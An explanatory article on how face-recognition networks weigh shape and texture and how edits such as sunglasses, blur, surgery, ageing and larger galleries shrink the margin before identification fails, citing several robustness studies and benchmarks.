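The network follows texture when it conflicts with shape, because texture adds more points to the score. However, only shape distinguishes Anna from Carla, so the network can identify Anna without texture but not without shape. The score drops are misleading here too, since removing texture lowers Anna's score by 5 points and removing shape lowers it by only 4.

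A network may also have learned more about a cue than its answers show. One object-recognition network named the shape in 62 percent of Cutler and colleagues' shaded pictures. After they retrained only its final layer, using pictures whose texture was no help, it did so in at least 95 percent. The earlier layers had already extracted the information, but the final layer had given it too little weight.

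### Removing one cue at a time

Researchers can measure how much a network relies on a cue by weakening that cue in ordinary pictures and counting how many answers stay correct. Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 photographs of objects. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them, using 9 tiles to break up the overall outline and 36 to break up local parts as well.

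The standard network ResNet50 kept 80 percent of its original accuracy on images with weakened texture and 83 percent on images cut into 9 shuffled tiles. With 36 tiles it kept only 28 percent, compared with 76 percent for people, though the same design kept 62 percent after more modern training. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture.

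The team counted an answer as correct only if its softmax probability was above 0.5. A network could therefore score lower because its confidence fell, even if it still ranked the right category first. The results were nearly identical when the team used the top-ranked answer regardless of its probability.

Jiang and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a larger loss of accuracy may mean only that the edit did more damage, not that the network relies more on the cue. By the measures Burgert's team used to check its edits, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape.

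To compare edits of equal strength, Jiang and colleagues measured how well simple image statistics could still separate the categories. They calculated how far apart the categories were, divided by how spread out the pictures were within each category. If J is this ratio, the damage done by an edit is

damage = 1 − J(edited) / J(original)

If the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. A blur and a distortion that both score 0.25 remove about the same amount of useful information, so the researchers can compare their effects on a network.

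One study used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and a warping grid to disrupt shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from the blur. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

Blur affects shape as well as texture. At one typical setting, it reduced one of the team's two measures of shape to 57 percent of its original value, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may have come from softened contours. Jiang and colleagues accept that their edits don't isolate shape and texture perfectly, and that the result holds only for the edits, networks and pictures they used.

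Those pictures were all of objects, but the objection about unequal damage still applies to the face experiments, including the pixel comparison by Strehle and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues show that sliding a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers some standard measures of shape, even though the object is as easy to recognise as before. Pixel distance has a similar defect. Moving a woman's mouth slightly can change the pixels as much as replacing it with a stranger's, even though the face with the moved mouth may still pass for hers on another day.

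## When a falling score becomes a failed identification

Opinions differ on whether a score drop matters when it doesn't change the answer. Some consider it harmless, since a phone with a threshold of 0.40 unlocks at a similarity of 0.60 just as it does at 0.90, and its owner can't tell the difference. Others consider it an early sign of failure, because the score is closer to the threshold and another change, such as poor light or a pair of glasses, could push it below.

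Whether a falling score leads to a failed identification depends on the margin before the drop. A drop of 0.10 hardly matters if the correct person still scores far above both the threshold and everyone else in the gallery, but it can make the identification fail if the score was already close to the threshold or to another person's score.

### How the room runs out

Take a gallery search with a threshold of 0.40. The scores are invented.

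| Search | Correct person's score | Best wrong score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 0.62 | 0.25 | Correct match |
| With sunglasses | 0.50 | 0.25 | Correct match |
| With blur | 0.50 | 0.25 | Correct match |
| With sunglasses and blur | 0.38 | 0.25 | No match |
| With sunglasses, in a larger gallery | 0.50 | 0.52 | Wrong match |

Sunglasses and blur each lower the score by 0.12. Neither alone pushes it below the threshold, but together they do, although the correct person still ranks first. In the last row, the correct person's score is well above the threshold, but the larger gallery contains a lookalike who scores higher. This is the most dangerous failure because the system names an innocent person. A threshold of 0.55 would reject the lookalike, but also the correct person in every row except the first.

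### Nearly three years of photographs

*Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports the view that a falling score is harmless. The researchers enrolled 492 people at a test centre on a German university campus and photographed them repeatedly between June 2022 and February 2025, with the same lighting, background and camera positions each time. They analysed 2,476 recordings of people with neutral expressions and no glasses.

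The main results come from a commercial algorithm that scores pairs of photographs from 0 to 1. Frontal pairs of the same person averaged 0.9885, and those of different people averaged 0.0554. The team considered 0.755 a realistic threshold, and none of the 41,600 same-person comparisons fell below it. The only false matches were 24 comparisons between identical twins.

To measure the effect of time, the team compared each person's later photographs with their first one.

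| Year after the first photograph | Comparisons | Average change in score | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,333 | −0.0093 | 0.0652 |
| Second | 475 | −0.0149 | 0.0691 |
| Third | 264 | −0.0155 | 0.0543 |

Even the largest fall would only take a perfect score of 1 down to 0.93. The averages probably overstate the effect of ageing. At least a quarter of the first-year values are zero because they come from comparing a first photograph with itself. Without those values, the average first-year fall would be at least 0.012, so most of the third-year drop had already appeared in the first year. Scores also varied more from day to day than they changed over the whole period.

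The camera angle mattered much more. The studio took pictures from several directions at the same moment, so ageing couldn't affect the comparison. Pictures taken from 45 degrees below averaged a score of 0.8912 against the frontal view, and 138 of them scored below the threshold. The algorithm couldn't process another 11.55 percent of the pictures, which brought the total rejection rate to 17.12 percent. From 45 degrees above, the total was 7.31 percent.

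The open-source networks in the study lend some support to the early-warning view, since their scores fell more steeply over time than those of the commercial algorithms. Schulz and colleagues extrapolated the trend and concluded that scores could eventually fall below the threshold, especially with less robust algorithms. They recommend taking new reference photographs periodically. But their participants were about 31 years old on average, and a straight line fitted to less than three years of data may poorly predict the next ten years.

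### Before and after plastic surgery

Surgery can change the face itself much faster than ageing does. In *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery*, Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) collected 7,160 photographs of 1,259 patients, taken before and after procedures such as nose surgery, facelifts and eyelid surgery. When they compared the photographs using AdaFace, the network matched 99.6 percent of the same-person pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

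A separate group of 366 patients had only nose surgery, and each contributed one pair of photographs. The network matched 99.5 percent of the pairs, failing on about two. This fits Ferrari and colleagues' finding that swapping noses between photographs seldom changes the identification. The surgery team reported match rates but no similarity scores, so many patients' scores could have fallen without causing a failure.

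Surgery moved at least one of three nasal proportions closer to the surgeons' ideal in 96.2 percent of the nose-surgery group. However, the study used only frontal photographs, and some of the most important changes, such as removing a bump from the bridge, show mainly in profile. The pictures came from surgeons' Instagram accounts, so the surgeons chose which results to show. Varghaei and colleagues also warn that some pictures may have been retouched.

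Older systems did worse. The team cites a 2012 study by Jillela and Ross that found significant drops in accuracy after surgery. Better networks are probably one reason for the improvement, though the two studies also used different photographs.

### Sunglasses and blur together

A change that causes no misidentification by itself can shrink the margin so much that a second change causes one. Tian, Wu and colleagues measured this directly in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024). They used an app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 good photographs of white men and women, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. Each person's newest photograph was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. The team searched separate galleries of 575 women and 575 men.

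For every search, the researchers subtracted the highest score for anyone else from the correct person's score. This lead is positive when the correct person ranks first and negative when someone else does. They measured how far the whole distribution of leads moved when they altered the probes. The table gives the results for AdaFace.

| Change to the probe | Fall in the lead, women | Fall in the lead, men | Wrong person first, women | Wrong person first, men |
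|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.52% | 0% |
| Blur (sigma 4.6) | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.17% | 0% |
| Shrunk to 37 by 37 pixels | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 0.370 | 0.360 | 4.52% | 1.57% |
| Sunglasses and shrinking | 0.336 | 0.333 | 3.30% | 0.87% |

The correct person's lead over the best wrong score shrank mostly because the correct person's score fell. The best wrong score changed much less. Sunglasses and blur together reduced the lead by nearly the sum of their separate effects, but they caused far more failures than the two did separately. Among the 575 women, sunglasses alone caused three failures and blur alone caused one, while the two together caused 26.

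The shape of the distribution explains why. Suppose the leads follow a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Lowering every lead by 0.19 makes only about 0.2 percent of them negative, because few people started with a lead smaller than that. Lowering them by 0.37 makes about 5 percent negative. The second drop is roughly twice as large but causes about 30 times as many failures, because it reaches a part of the curve where leads are much more common.

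Hiding the eyes caused only part of the drop in scores. When Tian and colleagues also added sunglasses to every gallery photograph, they recovered 28 to 38 percent of the lost lead, depending on the network and the sex of the people. The eyes were still hidden, so this part of the loss must have come from comparing a face with sunglasses to a face without them. Training on photographs with sunglasses also reduced errors. Networks trained on a set in which 23 percent of the photographs showed sunglasses made 43 percent fewer errors on the women than networks trained without such photographs, and made no errors on the men.

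Real sunglasses may lower similarity more than these digital ones. They did so in a check on an older collection of photographs, possibly because of bright reflections on the lenses.

### Why a larger gallery leaves less room

Adding strangers to a gallery doesn't change the correct person's score, but it can raise the highest score among the strangers, because each new one may score higher than all those already there.

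If each stranger has a probability q of scoring above some value, and the strangers' scores are independent, the probability that at least one of N strangers does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose one stranger in 100,000 scores above 0.40 against a particular probe. A gallery of 500 people then has a 0.5 percent chance of containing such a lookalike. The chance rises to 5 percent with 5,000 people and 21 percent with 24,000, and with a million people a lookalike is practically certain.

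Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured the best wrong scores in galleries of about these sizes. They used ArcFace to search police portraits of Black men, after removing every photograph of the person they were searching for. The last two columns of the table show the lead that a hypothetical correct person would have over the best wrong score, with a score of 0.60 before an edit and 0.40 after it.

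| Gallery photographs | Average best wrong score | Lead at 0.60 | Lead at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.181 | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 0.249 | 0.351 | 0.151 |
| About 24,000 | 0.406 | 0.194 | −0.006 |

The same drop of 0.20 leaves the correct person ranked first in the two smaller galleries but not in the largest. A test on a small gallery can therefore make an edit seem safer than it would be in a police database. Argueta and colleagues mention a wrongful arrest in Michigan that followed a search of 49 million photographs.

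The averages are imprecise because the team searched for only eight people, and the difference between the two smaller galleries was not statistically significant. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photograph collection, which could explain some of the jump. But the trend agrees with earlier work by Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that as they enrolled more people, the best wrong scores rose and the correct scores stayed largely the same. The number of people who resemble the probe in sex and race matters most, so adding men to a gallery makes little difference to a search for a woman.

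Human checks can miss these errors because lookalikes mislead people too. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants memorise a face and then look for it among six portraits, one of which was the best wrong match from a gallery search. When the real person was absent, participants picked the lookalike 8 percent of the time if it came from the smallest gallery and 20 percent if it came from the largest. The share who correctly answered that the person was absent fell from 59 to 38 percent.

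### Accuracy on good and poor photographs

Algorithms can search large galleries with few failures if the photographs are good. NIST's continuing evaluation of one-to-many searches includes tests with 12 million people. In February 2023, the best algorithm on police portraits was correct 99.88 percent of the time, failing about once in 830 searches, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 percent for algorithms from NEC, one of the leading developers. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had come first in most scenarios of the latest round, but a ranking doesn't show how often an algorithm fails.

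NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes these low error rates to the photographs, which were mostly excellent portraits of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. It reports lower accuracy for poor webcam images and for "wild" photographs taken without such controls. A system that almost never fails on portraits may therefore have only a small margin before identification fails when the probe comes from a security camera. Strong blur also left a small margin in the tests by Pangelinan and colleagues.

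An eyebrow edit that lowers the score by 0.05 would thus be harmless for nearly every portrait but could change the result for many security-camera images. The same evaluation can support both opinions about score drops, depending on which photographs a system handles.

### Four edits in a row

Small changes can also accumulate when someone edits the same portrait repeatedly. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, six models followed sequences of four written instructions, such as changing the hair colour and then adding a hat. The researchers compared each result with other photographs of the same celebrity and kept the highest cosine similarity. They then averaged the percentage fall over the four steps:

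average fall = ¼ × [(s₀ − s₁)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₂)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₃)/s₀ + (s₀ − s₄)/s₀]

Here s₀ is the similarity before editing, and s₁ to s₄ are the similarities after each of the four edits. If the scores were 0.96, 0.77, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62, the average fall would be 28 percent, but the last score would be 35 percent below the first. If similarity keeps falling with each edit, the average understates the loss after the fourth.

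On one set of celebrity portraits, similarity fell by an average of 29 to 33 percent for four of the five models tested and by 89 percent for the fifth, Flux-Dev. For the first four, it fell by 19 to 28 percent when they changed the hair and by 32 to 53 percent when they changed the direction of the head or gaze. Turning a real head also lowers similarity, so part of the fall after these pose edits comes from the pose itself, not from changes to the person's features.

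The study measured similarity, but its starting scores allow a rough estimate of when identification would fail. It included only portraits with a similarity above 0.95, so a fall of 33 percent leaves at least 0.64, far above the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.25 in the IDFace study. Flux-Dev's average fall leaves about 0.10, which is below those thresholds. Most of the models could therefore lower the score considerably and still produce a face that a system would match, but Flux-Dev's faces would usually not match.

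Scores for ordinary photographs would have less room to fall before identification failed. In the tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, two photographs of the same person had an average similarity of about 0.47, which a fall of a third would reduce to about 0.31. The celebrity portraits' scores above 0.95 suggest that the reference photographs included nearly identical copies of them. Losing that unusually close match might explain part of the average fall.

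The models also made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. So someone who asks for four small edits may get five changes, and the extra one can lower the score further.

### Finding the point of failure

Testing a system on one version of an edit shows whether it still identifies the face, but not how close it came to failing. To address this, Richard Webster and colleagues in 2018 applied blur, noise, lower contrast and other changes to photographs at 200 strengths each, and plotted the share of faces that five algorithms still matched correctly. The line stays flat while a change does no harm and drops at the strength where matching begins to fail.

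The curves showed differences that did not appear in an ordinary accuracy test. One version of the FaceNet network was right for 99.2 percent of pairs of LFW photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for OpenFace, a similar network. Yet in most of the experiments, FaceNet failed at much milder changes than OpenFace did. Blinking is common, but three of the five algorithms got much worse when the team gradually closed the eyes of computer-generated faces.

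These algorithms are now old, but the method is still useful. It is limited for studying confidence because the curve shows only matches. The curve can stay flat while the similarity score falls steadily towards the threshold, so researchers would need to plot the scores as well to see a failure coming.

Response curves normally vary one thing at a time. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023), instead looked for harmful combinations of changes in pose, age, apparent gender, smile and glasses. They used generated faces and set a maximum for each kind of change, beyond which the face might no longer look like the same person. They also limited the combination:

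(pose change / its maximum)² + (age change / its maximum)² + … ≤ 1

The sum has one term for each of the five kinds of change. A face could have two changes at 70 percent of their maximum, since 0.49 + 0.49 is 0.98, but not two at 80 percent. A program then searched within this limit for a version of the face that the network would match to someone else.

With 100,000 identities to choose from, ArcFace still identified 84.9 percent of faces correctly under the changes found by the search, and two versions of FaceNet identified 76.9 and 71.0 percent. Glasses were the most effective change against all three networks, while smile and apparent gender were among the least effective. Accuracy under these changes fell from around 85 percent to around 70 percent as the number of identities rose from 5,000 to a million.

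These are failure rates for the worst combination the program could find, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary changes cause errors. The researchers also judged by eye how far a face could change and still be the same person. When they allowed changes eight times as large, ArcFace's accuracy fell to 4.1 percent, but some of those faces may no longer have looked like the same person.

Such searches are slow and must be repeated for each network. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) therefore provides RobFace, a fixed set of 26,336 altered samples covering eight kinds of change, including glasses, masks, lighting, age and pose. A developer runs a network on the samples and counts the match decisions that remain correct, which is more than 200 times faster than a new search.

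Zhang and Sun tested nine networks and compared the results with those of the slower method. The correlations ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting. They had used five of the networks to select the samples, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive, but it was also strong for the other four. A high correlation means that RobFace ranks networks in much the same order as the slower method, but the failure rates can still differ, as they did noticeably for lighting.

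RobFace records only decisions, so a network can get a perfect result even if its scores fall almost to the threshold. Testing each change separately is still useful, because resistance to one change doesn't guarantee resistance to another. One of the nine networks was among the best at handling changes in pose but among the worst at handling glasses.
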